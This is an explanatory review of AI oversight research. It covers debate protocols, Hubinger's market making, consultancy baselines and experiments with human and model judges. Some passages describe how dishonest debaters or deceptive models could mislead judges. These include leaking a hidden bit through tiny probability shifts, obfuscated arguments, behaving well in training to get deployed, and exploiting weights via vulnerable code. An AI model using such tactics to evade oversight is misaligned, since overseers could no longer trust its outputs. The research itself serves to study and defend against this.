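They analyse this in the version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice states probabilities. To pass on one hidden bit of information, she can move every probability up slightly if the bit is 1 and down slightly if it is 0. If the shift is less than 1/(16*d*), with the same *d* as in the judge's sampling formula, Bob has almost no chance of winning a challenge. But the shifts all go the same way, so over a long enough debate they reveal the bit.

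With *d* at its minimum of 150, the largest shift this guarantee covers is about 0.04 percentage points. Sending the message would take on the order of millions of steps, so this leak looks impractical. The bridge example is more worrying because choosing among true pieces of evidence gives Alice much more freedom than making tiny changes to a probability, but the theorems don't measure that freedom.

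As a partial remedy, Bob may also challenge the average of Alice's errors over recent steps. Random errors tend to cancel but a deliberate shift doesn't, so averaging 100 steps lets him detect a shift about a tenth as large as he could from a single step. The judge has to do more work to check this challenge.

### Tests with real models

The papers on prover-estimator debate and on sensitivity contain proofs and no experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation* leaves adapting its protocol to language model training for future work, and says this may require looser rules. It suggests keeping the unequal roles, with one model proposing and defending a solution while the other looks for flaws and estimates how plausible each piece of evidence is. Those estimates could come from asking a model the same question several times, or from the probabilities it gives to the words "yes" and "no".

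Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues, and others have tested language models in debates inspired by the theory, but without these scoring rules. In the forum discussion, one of the protocol's defenders thought that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and hoped to build sets of questions designed to elicit them. Barnes agreed, and argued that a useful test should measure whether well-trained judges who study each debate closely reach the right answer very reliably. A small average improvement over a baseline could hide the problem, because an obfuscated argument needs to work only on the questions where a dishonest debater chooses to use one.

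## Market making: predicting what the judge will finally believe

In prover-estimator debate, Bob states how likely Alice's claims are to be true. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) instead proposed training a model, the predictor, to give probabilities that forecast what the judge will believe at the end of an exchange. A second model, the adversary, writes all the arguments. It doesn't defend an answer of its own, and it earns reward for moving the forecast in either direction.

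### The training loop

For a yes-or-no question, training goes as follows:

1. The predictor reads the question and states the probability that the judge will end up saying yes.
2. The adversary writes the argument that it expects to change this prediction the most.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new prediction.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the prediction settles or the exchange reaches a set length.
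5. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

Call the prediction in round *t* *p*ₜ and the judge's final probability *v*. Each model is trained to make its own loss as low as possible:

- Predictor's loss: −*v* log *p*ₜ − (1 − *v*) log(1 − *p*ₜ)
- Adversary's loss: −|*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ|

The predictor's loss is lowest when its prediction equals the judge's final probability. The adversary's loss is the negative of the size of the change it causes, so a bigger change lowers its loss.

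Suppose the question is whether to go to Bali rather than Alaska, and the predictor starts at 60%.

| Adversary's argument | Prediction before | Prediction after | Adversary's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The judge's passport won't arrive in time | 60% | 20% | 0.40 |
| An expedited passport takes only two weeks | 20% | 85% | 0.65 |
| A flight booked today will serve as the proof of travel that the expedited service requires | 85% | 90% | 0.05 |

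The prediction has nearly stopped moving, so the judge reads the three arguments and gives a final probability of 90%. Using natural logarithms, the predictor's loss is 0.55 for its opening prediction of 60%, 1.47 for 20%, 0.34 for 85% and 0.33 for its last prediction of 90%. The loss was highest at 20% because the predictor didn't anticipate the reply to the passport objection. With enough training, it should learn to anticipate such replies, predict 90% from the start and stay there whatever the adversary writes, in which case the adversary would earn no reward.

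The developer deploys the predictor and discards the adversary. A user who asks a question gets the prediction without any exchange of arguments. Hubinger didn't expect the adversary to be much use by the end of training, because the predictor keeps learning to account for the adversary's arguments.

### Why it is called market making

In a prediction market, people trade "yes" shares, which pay $1 if some event happens, and "no" shares, which pay $1 if it doesn't. If a "yes" share costs 60 cents and a "no" share costs 40 cents, the market puts the event's probability at 60%. Suppose a trader with $60 can change that probability. If she can raise it to 85%, she buys 100 "yes" shares, which will then be worth $85 on average. If she can lower it to 20%, she buys 150 "no" shares, which will then be worth $120 on average. In both cases, she makes more money the further she can move the probability.

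A price that stays stable while such traders are present suggests that none of them can move the probability any further, and that the price already reflects everything they might do. In market making, the event is the judge saying yes. The predictor sets the price, as a market maker does, and the adversary is the trader, who uses arguments to change the event's probability. A settled prediction should therefore show what the judge would believe after hearing every relevant argument, though the judge never has to read most of them.

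### Why each model should look only one step ahead

Hubinger requires both models to be myopic, meaning that each optimizes only for its current step. An adversary that planned ahead could get more reward by releasing its information in pieces.

Suppose the prediction starts at 50% and the adversary has conclusive evidence, which is equally likely to favour yes or no. Presenting it moves the prediction to 100% or 0%, and the adversary earns 0.50. But the adversary could first present a weaker clue that points the right way three times in four. This moves the prediction to 75% or 25%, and the adversary earns 0.25. Presenting the conclusive evidence next confirms the clue three times in four, for another 0.25, and overturns it one time in four, for 0.75. The second step therefore earns 0.375 on average, which brings the total to 0.625. A myopic adversary considers only the immediate reward,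 so it presents the conclusive evidence first, for 0.50 instead of 0.25.

Katja Grace had earlier suggested paying a liar whenever their information changes your mind. Christiano eventually rejected her idea because the liar could make the most money by splitting the information into tiny pieces. Hubinger doesn't consider the need for myopia a special weakness of market making, because he thinks almost every method of this kind needs some form of it.

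The predictor has to be myopic because its predictions can affect what happens next. If it planned ahead, it might steer the exchange towards a verdict that is easy to predict.

Debate requires a looser kind of myopia than market making, because debaters have to plan several statements ahead. A debater with goals beyond the current debate might behave well during training just to get deployed, so an overseer would have to work out whether its plans extend past the debate. In market making, any planning beyond the current step is a warning sign, and Hubinger expects such planning to be easier to detect. He suggests asking the judge, with the predictor's help, how likely each model is to be planning ahead, and adding the answer to that model's loss. In the discussion of his post, he said it was still largely unknown whether this would work.

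### Open-ended questions and cross-examination

A probability alone is of limited use, especially since the predictor will sometimes be wrong and doesn't explain its forecasts. For open-ended questions, the predictor instead assigns a probability to every answer the judge might write. Its loss is −log of the probability it assigned to the answer the judge wrote. The adversary's reward becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new forecast and the old one, which measures how badly the old forecast predicts the new one.

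Suppose the predictor gives Bali 50%, Alaska 40% and Hawaii 10%. An argument that swaps the figures for Bali and Alaska earns the adversary about 0.02. An argument that raises Hawaii to 80% and lowers the other two to 10% each earns 1.36. In the 2018 debate game, a debater who switched to Hawaii halfway through was supposed to lose, but in market making the adversary does well by bringing up a good answer that nobody had considered.

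Cross-examination is easy to add to market making. Each argument comes with a saved copy of the adversary that wrote it, which the adversary can question in the next step. If the passport objection was a lie that moved the prediction from 60% to 20%, exposing it should move the prediction back to 60% and earn the adversary 0.40, so the adversary has a reason to expose its own earlier lies. The predictor should learn to expect this and stop reacting to such lies, so they would no longer earn the adversary any reward. This works only for lies that questioning can expose.

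### How far the judge's settled belief can be trusted

Hubinger argues that market making has a slightly better goal than debate between two debaters, though he said he didn't hold this view very strongly. Debate shows what the judge believes after hearing the best case for each of two answers, while the adversary in market making can argue for any answer. Both methods fail if the judge finds some false argument more convincing than every true one, even after hearing all the replies.

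A judge may also have bad reasons to stop changing their mind. One reader pointed out that the opening argument could persuade the judge to ignore everything after it. Another gave the example of a message that tells the judge to run out of the room, which would make the prediction stable only because the judge would read nothing more.

Some questions take too long to settle. A reader asked how the predictor would handle a question as hard as "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" was for an educated person in 1690. People have argued about it for centuries without reaching a stable view. If training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns to forecast what the judge thinks at that point. Hubinger intended to stop only once the prediction settles, but he said he couldn't really tell how a trained predictor would treat a question that takes longer to settle than any it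 saw in training.

### Adding up N numbers

In a comment on Hubinger's post, the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued that market making requires more of the judge than debate does. A debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, while a judge in market making has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments without any reason to trust whoever wrote them.

Shah's example is finding the sum of *N* numbers when each argument can refer to only two numbers and their sum. In debate, the two sides can keep halving the list to find a wrong subtotal, so the transcript's length grows with log *N*. In market making, the judge has no reason to believe the adversary's subtotals, so the adversary has to show every addition, and the length grows with *N*. For 1,024 numbers, debate takes about ten rounds, while market making takes 1,023 additions. Shah put debate at the complexity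 class PSPACE and market making at only NP.

Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own answers to other questions. The judge would then listen to only two kinds of argument:

- The sum of a list with one number in it is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is *z*, because the predictor says that the first half adds up to *x* and the second half to *y*, and *x* + *y* = *z*.

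Suppose the predictor is asked for the sum of the list 3, 5, 2, 7. For a single number, the judge accepts only the right answer, so the predictor has to learn it. It then has to answer 8 for the first pair and 9 for the second, because the judge will accept only those sums. If it answers 20 for the whole list, the adversary earns a reward by pointing out that 8 + 9 is 17. The same reasoning covers lists of any length. At the end of training, the predictor gives the right total immediately, and the judge never needs to read more than one argument. In his post, Hubinger changed the rules to let the adversary ask the predictor about other questions.

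#### Circular support

Shah answered that the judge would now be trusting answers nobody had checked, many of which would be wrong early in training. The adversary could cite a wrong answer, and the judge's verdict would then train the predictor as if that answer were right.

Even a fully trained predictor could give false answers that support each other. In Shah's example, the adversary defends "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and defends "2 + 5 = 8" by citing its answer that 8 − 5 = 2. The mistake is obvious here, but with much longer equations the judge might be able to check only that each follows from the other.

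To rule this out, every argument has to rest on simpler questions than the one it answers, down to questions the judge can check directly. Half a list is simpler than the whole list, but it is much less clear what the simpler questions would be for a policy proposal or a scientific report. Hubinger thought a judge could in theory find them for any claim a computer could settle, but Shah thought no judge would manage this in practice. Another reader suggested that judges would naturally prefer straightforward calculations, so correct answers would spread from easy questions to harder ones. The same reader agreed that this was less plausible outside mathematics.

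Shah thought debate handled circular arguments better than market making, because a debate follows a path through the argument and the opponent can point out when it circles back. A circle longer than the transcript could still go unnoticed.

#### A missing equilibrium

Shah also doubted that training would settle on the truth, because the adversary earns nothing once the predictor is right and stays right. Suppose the question is how many of a very large number of tossed coins came up heads. The judge can look at only one coin at a time and counts each unseen coin as half a head. If the adversary reveals coins at random, each one moves the judge's estimate up or down by half a head. The predictor can't know which way the estimate will move, so the adversary earns about 0.5 every round and has no reason to help the predictor settle on the true total.

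Hubinger replied that this adversary wouldn't be myopic. It would choose random arguments because of how they affect the predictor's training, whereas he wanted an adversary that takes the predictor as given and picks the best argument against it. Shah pointed out that the random strategy gets more reward at every step, so an adversary could adopt it without planning ahead. They were using "myopic" in different senses, and Hubinger accepted that training would need an extra constraint to produce an adversary that was myopic in his sense.

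Shah's doubt seems reasonable even under Hubinger's definition. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger notes that the adversary gets no reward at equilibrium but is still needed to rule out wrong answers. If no argument earns reward, training does nothing to keep the adversary good at finding mistakes. Irving and colleagues had a similar worry about debate, that both debaters might become honest and then forget how to catch lies. Debate at least has an equilibrium to return to when the debaters take turns in a zero-sum game.

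### The claim about complexity classes

When the adversary can cite the predictor's answers, Hubinger's proofs put market making at EXP, the class of questions that a computer can answer in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and lies within NEXP. The proof treats a long computation much like the list of numbers. To argue about the computer's state after step 1,000, the adversary cites the predictor's answer about step 999, and the judge checks one step. The judge can do this for exponentially many steps because the step numbers stay short. For example, 2^1,000 has only 1,001 binary digits.

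A stronger version lets arguments include pointers, which are references to texts of any length that the judge can look up piece by piece. The judge can then handle a computer state too large to read in full. This version reaches R, the class of all yes-or-no questions that some computer program is guaranteed to answer eventually.

Less than a week later, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Hubinger showed that three other proposals also reach EXP. One of these is amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who has the model's help. Reaching EXP therefore doesn't set market making apart from them.

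These results don't contradict Shah's NP claim. He was describing the version without citations, while the EXP and R proofs require a judge who believes the predictor's answers and a predictor that training has made perfect. The proofs also require the judge to reject every argument outside a few fixed forms, which would be hard to arrange for questions in ordinary language.

### Paying for better decisions

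Rewarding changes of belief gives the adversary a reason to leave out context. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give an example in which a judge thinks an event is 10% likely. A striking claim raises this to 40%, but the claim with its context raises it only to 20%. A seller who is paid for the immediate change in belief will mention the claim and leave out the context. In Hubinger's scheme, the adversary would do the same in its first step and earn 0.30. It would then earn another 0.20 by adding the context in the next step, so the omission does little harm as long as there is a next step.

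Their own version handles decisions as well as forecasts. Copies of a model take turns adding a piece of information or staying silent. At the end, the judge uses everything revealed to estimate how much each piece improved the decision. Each copy's reward is that improvement minus the cost of its information. A fixed group of copies could collude, so the number is left open and another copy can always join and expose them.

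Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that only the first copy speaks at equilibrium. It offers the information that looks most valuable to the judge among the options that no later copy would gain by adding to. This isn't always the best information. Suppose a true claim has a misleading rebuttal that is easy to make but very hard to answer. The first copy won't make the claim, because another copy would rebut it and no copy would find it worth the effort to defend. The judge then makes the wrong choice. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest, but don't prove, that the effort needed to defend the right answer might limit how bad the outcome can be.

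### What the experiments tested

Few people have followed up the proposal. About five years after Hubinger published it, the Alignment Forum's *Market making (AI safety technique)* page listed only three posts, including his own. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) describes a toy version built with openly available language models for an AI alignment course. It showed that such models could play the roles, but it had no training step, and Holmes said it didn't evaluate how well the method works.

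Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a larger test. They prompted one copy of a model to answer a question with a claim, its reasoning and a probability. A second copy then wrote an argument meant to shift that probability as far as possible, and the first copy answered again. They repeated this until the first copy had given ten answers or its last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The researchers compared the accuracy of the last answer with that of the first.

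They used 16 models and five sets of two-choice questions. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, Scruples covers everyday moral dilemmas, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 covers general knowledge. The other two sets come from ETHICS, a collection of questions about moral judgement. The table gives the average change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Questions | GPT, 5 models | Qwen3, 7 models | Llama 3, 4 models |
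| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | +2.74 | +6.08 | +5.00 |
| Scruples | +1.19 | +6.05 | +1.14 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +0.99 | +6.67 | +0.89 |
| ETHICS, commonsense | +1.77 | +6.05 | +0.66 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.00 | +9.99 | −0.86 |

Results varied widely around these averages. Qwen3's 14-billion-parameter model gained 20 points on the justice questions, but accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. The larger of the two openly available GPT models did worse on four of the five sets. Gho and colleagues think mid-sized models gain most because they can follow the arguments but are still uncertain enough to change their answers.

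The comparison doesn't show that the adversary's arguments caused the gains. A model that gets up to ten attempts at a question might improve just by thinking again, and the baseline was its first attempt. The stopping rule is also loose. It counts probabilities of 45%, 55% and 60% as settled, although the answer has changed from no to yes.

The experiment also differs from Hubinger's proposal in ways that matter more than its size:

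| | Hubinger's proposal | Gho and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Both models learn from their losses | None, only prompting |
| Judge | A person, separate from both models | None, the predictor's last answer is the verdict |
| What the predictor estimates | The judge's final belief | Whether its own claim is right |
| Use after training | The predictor answers without arguments | The model needs the arguments to improve |

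The experiment tests whether a model corrects itself when a copy of it argues back. It doesn't test whether a predictor can learn what a weaker judge would come to believe, or whether training converges, which was Shah's main doubt. Gho and colleagues assumed that both copies argue in good faith and left deceptive arguments for later work.

They report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, though debate sometimes produced larger gains over its own baseline. The main text doesn't give the rules of those debates, so it is hard to tell which debate design market making was compared with.

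## Consultancy and the other baselines: what debate is measured against

Judge accuracy after a debate doesn't by itself show whether the debate helped. Judges who are right 75% of the time might have done worse, better or just as well without it. Experimenters therefore put the same questions through a simpler procedure, called a baseline, and report the difference in accuracy. They have used several baselines, and debate can do better than one but worse than another.

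### Where consultancy came from

In the 2019 OpenAI trials, Barnes and colleagues planned to compare debate with two baselines, the judge's accuracy before seeing any argument and after reading one explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. They dropped these comparisons when they turned to rewriting the rules. The second baseline closely resembles what *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* called consultancy in 2023.

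In that experiment, the judge sees a question and two answers, one of them right. The experimenters assign a consultant one answer to defend, with an even chance that it is the wrong one. The judge and the consultant take turns until the judge ends the session. The judge knows which answer the consultant is defending, so a consultant who refused to answer questions would look dishonest. A consultant can write 1,500 characters per turn, including 500 of checked quotations, which is twice a debater's allowance and keeps the amount of text per round the same. In both formats, the judge's score falls slightly with each extra round, because otherwise the judge could keep going until the experts had revealed the whole story.

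Consultancy models RLHF when the people giving feedback can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A model trained this way may learn to mislead people without being told to. In consultancy, the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so it has to mislead people to win them over. The 2023 paper therefore calls consultancy a worst-case variant of RLHF, but acknowledges that a real RLHF model may be right much more than half the time.

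This version is called assigned consultancy. Kenton and colleagues changed it slightly by fixing the number of rounds and running a separate consultancy for each answer to every question.

### What each comparison isolates

In direct answering, the judge gets no help. Khan and colleagues call a judge in this condition "naive". On a hidden-text task, experimenters can also give the judge the whole text to measure how well the judge does with all the evidence. This is closer to a ceiling than a baseline, although debate could in principle beat it if a debater pointed out a passage the judge would have overlooked.

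In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. In double consultancy, the judge reads a case for each answer, and the two consultants never respond to each other. Ensembled consultancy also uses a case for each answer, but the judge assesses them separately and the experimenters average the two results.

| Baseline | What the judge gets | What the comparison with debate measures |
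| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answering | The question and the two answers | The value of any help, including evidence the judge couldn't otherwise see |
| Answering with the full text | The text the debaters read | How close debate comes to giving the judge all the evidence |
| Assigned consultancy | One case, wrong half the time | The value of a second side and of replies, together |
| Ensembled consultancy | Both cases, assessed separately | The value of comparing the sides and of replies |
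| Double consultancy | Both cases at once | The value of debaters responding to each other |
| Open consultancy | A case for the answer the consultant chose | Whether opposition helps more than the model's own choice of answer |

Assigned consultancy is the most common of these comparisons with a one-sided advisor, but it is hard to interpret because the judge hears the case for the right answer only half the time, whereas a debate always includes it. Debate could therefore do better even if the debaters ignored each other. Double consultancy removes this difference, but another remains if the experimenters also train the models. They reward debaters for beating an opponent in front of the judge, and consultants for being convincing on their own. Even a debater who speaks only once may then learn to answer objections in advance.

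Averaging two separate consultancies can raise accuracy a lot without making the judge any more perceptive. Suppose a judge gives the right answer an 80% chance after an honest consultant defends it, and gives the wrong answer a 60% chance after a dishonest consultant defends that one. The judge sides with the consultant both times, so assigned consultancy scores 50%. But the right answer's probability is 80% in the first session and 40% in the second, which averages to 60%, so the ensemble gets the question right.

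### One judge, two baselines

Suppose a judge agrees with the consultant 90% of the time, whether or not the consultant is right. In assigned consultancy, the consultant is right on 50 out of 100 questions. The judge gets 45 of these right by agreeing, and 5 of the other 50 right by disagreeing, for a score of 50%.

If the consultant instead chooses which answer to defend, and chooses correctly on 80 of 100 questions, the judge gets 72 of those 80 right and 2 of the other 20, scoring 74%. If the same judge scores 65% after debates, debate is 15 points above assigned consultancy and 9 points below open consultancy.

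The judge is no better at spotting errors in the second case. A judge who ignored the arguments and accepted every answer would have scored 80%. To beat that, a judge has to reject more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers are four times as common here, so the judge has to be more than four times as likely to reject a given wrong answer as a given right one.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people online and told them that a model was right most of the time. The model, a version of GPT-4, answered 75% of the questions correctly. All the participants could talk to it, and half first had to read its arguments for both answers. Reading both sides improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong, but not overall. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers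 were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiments, in which people working with a model had done better than either people or models alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Some of the original gain may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy would do better than the person or the model alone, even if questioning the model never helped the person catch a mistake.

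### Should the consultant choose its answer?

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues that researchers should replace assigned consultancy with a version in which the consultant chooses. In his version, training works as follows:

1. The consultant picks an answer and writes a justification.
2. The judge reads both and says how likely the answer is to be right.
3. The consultant receives that probability as its reward.

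Once the consultant has been trained, the user takes its choice as the final answer, without asking the judge. Kenton et al. and Recchia et al. use "open consultancy" more loosely, for any setup where the consultant chooses, whether or not it has been trained to be convincing. Roger thinks the baseline is strong because of this training.

Roger's argument covers models that would like to deceive their users. He argues that a consultant that has learned in training to maximise its reward will pick the right answer whenever it knows that the best case for that answer would leave the judge more confident than the best case for the wrong one. Assigned consultancy also depends on true arguments being more convincing than false ones, and it needs a judge who can tell how convincing a true argument ought to be.

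Open consultancy might even beat debate if the judge's reactions are erratic. Suppose true arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to any one argument varies by about ten times that advantage. If the reactions are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the true argument wins only about 53% of debates. A consultant that can't predict these variations does best by always defending the right answer.

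Roger also describes debates in which the judge reads only Spanish and the text has few Spanish passages. The judge has to guess in most of these debates because it can't read the quotations. A consultant that doesn't know about the language problem still does best by defending the right answer, since the judge might be able to understand the evidence on that question.

Open consultancy may also suit questions that need a long calculation. A debater with an assigned answer has a reason to avoid a calculation that might contradict that answer, while a consultant can finish the calculation and then choose which answer to defend. Roger gave open consultancy with this kind of training a 70% chance of beating debate on the story questions used by Khan and colleagues, and a 50% chance on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

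#### The defence of assigned consultancy

One of the researchers who had used assigned consultancy said in reply to Roger's post that they never meant it as a practical way to get answers. They wanted to measure how much information each form of supervision gives the judge, which is easiest if the judge starts with none. If a model is already right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by agreeing with it, even if the supervision provides no information.

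The example with a consultant who is right 80% of the time shows why the starting point matters. Suppose debate verdicts are right 65% of the time and the model's and the judge's mistakes are independent. When a verdict contradicts the model, the model is still right 68% of the time, so a sensible judge would ignore the debate, as they would if verdicts were right 75% of the time. An experiment that started from the model's answer and counted only final verdicts would therefore give the same result for both debate protocols, but one that started from even odds would show the difference.

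According to the reply, open consultancy should also be compared with an open form of debate. A model trained through debate would learn to propose the answer most likely to win, so it too could benefit from choosing its answer, and it could do its calculations first. Roger accepted that he hadn't considered using debate as a training reward in this way, and that assigned consultancy makes sense as a "debugging baseline" for researchers trying to improve debate. He still thought a paper about how to use untrusted experts should compare debate with the best alternative.

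#### Whether the truth is more convincing without an opponent

Akbir Khan, the first author of the 2024 experiments on persuasive debaters, objected to treating an argument's persuasiveness as fixed. He said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge might accept either argument alone, but would have to choose between them after seeing both. He saw no reason to assume that *c*ᶜ is larger than *c*ⁱ in consultancy. If it is smaller, a deceptive consultant that can choose its answer will always defend the wrong one, whereas a consultant that is assigned an answer defends the right one half the time.

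Roger writes in his post that people should toss a coin in such cases instead of consulting the model. This is true, but people would have to recognize these cases, and a judge who finds the wrong argument more convincing probably won't. In his reply to Khan, Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably work worse than debate for very capable systems, because debaters' responses to each other often matter. He thought only experiments could show when this begins.

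Both baselines seem useful, for different purposes. Open consultancy shows whether debate is worth using with today's models, which usually choose the right answer. But its score depends heavily on how often they do. If the consultant in the example chose correctly on only 30 questions, the same judge's score would fall from 74% to 34%. Assigned consultancy doesn't depend on the model's honesty, but this also makes it easy to beat. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that it was probably a weak baseline, and said the evidence for debate would be strong if it clearly beat direct answering or matched answering from the full text.

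### Measuring the reward for honesty

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Its example is OpenTrust, a hypothetical protocol in which a model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. In a small test on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score above 90%, better than most forms of supervision with a weak judge, even though it involves no supervision.

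They propose measuring how much better a model does under a protocol by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. They call this the agent score difference:

agent score difference = log *p*ᵗ − log *p*ᶠ

Here *p*ᵗ is the probability the judge assigns to the right answer after the model argues for it, and *p*ᶠ is the probability the judge assigns to the wrong answer after the model argues for that one. The two come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to one. For the judge who assigns 80% to honest consultants' answers and 60% to dishonest consultants' answers, the difference is about 0.29, using natural logarithms. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 100% and the difference is zero. It is also zero if a judge assigns 90% to whatever answer the consultant defends, no matter how often the consultant would have chosen correctly.

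Sudhir and colleagues prefer the agent score difference because it doesn't require a guess about which answer a future model would choose. It also lets them use direct answering as a baseline, in which a model's reward depends on how strongly the judge already believes its answer without help. They then ask whether debate rewards the truth more strongly than this baseline does. In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the two runs produce the same transcript, so the agent score difference effectively measures the judge's accuracy, but in consultancy the two measures differ.

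For a demonstration, they used 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, each with a plausible wrong answer written by a model. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the arguments came from two Claude models, with and without a calculator, and from DeepSeek-V3. Besides debate and consultancy, they tested "propaganda", their simplified model of RLHF, in which the judge reads one argument for one answer and can't ask questions. They replaced logarithms with a squared-error score, which can't become infinite. On this scale, a perfect protocol scores 2, and one that rewards truth and falsehood equally scores 0.

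| Protocol | Average agent score difference |
| --- | --- |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Direct answering | 1.24 |
| Propaganda | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The four debate versions varied the number of turns and whether the debaters spoke in sequence or simultaneously, and neither choice had a significant effect. Debate beat consultancy by a very large margin but improved only modestly on the judge answering alone. Converted back into probabilities, the judge's average accuracy was about 81% alone and about 85% after simultaneous debates.

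Consultancy did much worse than propaganda, although both use a single one-sided advisor. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that conversation makes the judge easier to manipulate. But they also gave the advisors different instructions. They told the consultant that its only goal was to convince the judge, whether or not its answer or arguments were correct. The propaganda model got the same instructions as the debaters, which were to argue as well as it could and expect an opponent. This difference may explain some of the gap, so the result doesn't show that letting a judge ask questions does harm.

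The measure is limited because experimenters have to know the right answer and assume that a model instructed to defend a falsehood behaves like one that has decided to deceive. It is also an average, so Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at a protocol's worst results as well, because a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge could be enough for a model to steal its own weights.

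### More than 90% correct

The OpenAI team aimed for more than 90% correct verdicts, whatever the baseline. Barnes and colleagues also wanted participants to feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage. In theory, an honest debater can always steer the debate towards the flaw in a dishonest argument. If this holds in practice, honest debaters should win almost every time, and a small but statistically significant improvement would suggest that something was wrong.

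A high accuracy target also takes less time to test than a small improvement over a baseline. If judges get five of the first ten debates wrong, the protocol almost certainly misses a 90% target, because a protocol that met it would do this badly only about once in 600 attempts. Showing that debate raises accuracy from 75% to 80% would normally take about 1,100 debates and as many baseline sessions. If each took an hour, as the more careful OpenAI debates did, the judging would take 2,200 hours.

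In a 2025 comment on prover-estimator debate, Barnes still wanted very high reliability. She objected to looking for a significant margin over a baseline because that takes many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. By her standard, the 84% accuracy that human judges reached in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* isn't enough, even though it was ten points above assigned consultancy.

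The 90% target still depends on the choice of questions. Judges could reach it without help if the questions were easy, or miss it after excellent debates if some official answers were wrong. The OpenAI team chose its physics problems to avoid both risks. Anyone applying the target to a new set of questions would need to run direct answering to find out how much of the 90% came from the debate.

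## Experiments with human judges

OpenAI's 2019 trials produced rules for debate but no figures for accuracy under those rules. Researchers at New York University then began measuring accuracy, starting with a much simpler format.

### Arguments about a story the judge can skim

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question about a story, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, in up to 500 characters plus a few short quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer. They didn't respond to each other, so the design was double consultancy rather than debate.

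The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to search the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw quotations for both answers, and some saw the arguments as well as the quotations. Judges did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the workers said they distrusted the arguments, and those who said they had read them were no more accurate than those who said they had ignored them.

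Parrish and colleagues thought the arguments might help more if they answered each other, and tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Ten writers wrote rebuttals to the existing arguments. The researchers tried out 32 judges, kept the best 16 and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges could abstain, and the scoring at first made abstaining worthwhile if they were less than 60% sure, a threshold the researchers later raised to 75%.

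| Threshold for answering | What judges had besides the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% sure | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% sure | Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% sure | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% sure | Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments and rebuttals made no significant difference under either threshold. Bad writing doesn't seem to be the reason, since the researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and rated the honest ones higher than the dishonest ones.

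The main weakness of both studies is that judges could look for the answer themselves. In a trial run of the second study, the better judges typically spent about two minutes with the story before deciding, and judges in the main experiment were allowed five minutes. The arguments therefore had to improve on both what a careful reader could find and the quotations that the writers had picked out for both answers. Such quotations are a large part of what a debate normally gives a judge.

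### University debaters and hidden stories

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judges couldn't see the story at all. Nineteen people played all the roles, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team. The questions came from the same collection as before, but the researchers kept only those that people usually got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that needed more than a sentence or two of context.

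The judge first estimated the probability that each answer was right. Both debaters then wrote opening statements at the same time, of up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations. After that, the judge and the two debaters took turns until the judge decided to stop. On each turn, the judge could ask questions or tell a debater what still needed proving, and the debaters could see the judge's current probabilities. Assigned consultancy was the baseline. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human experts.

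| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 characters |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 characters |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 characters |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 characters |

The ten-point advantage of human debate over human consultancy was narrowly statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). Some questions had arguable or wrong official answers, so the researchers estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%.

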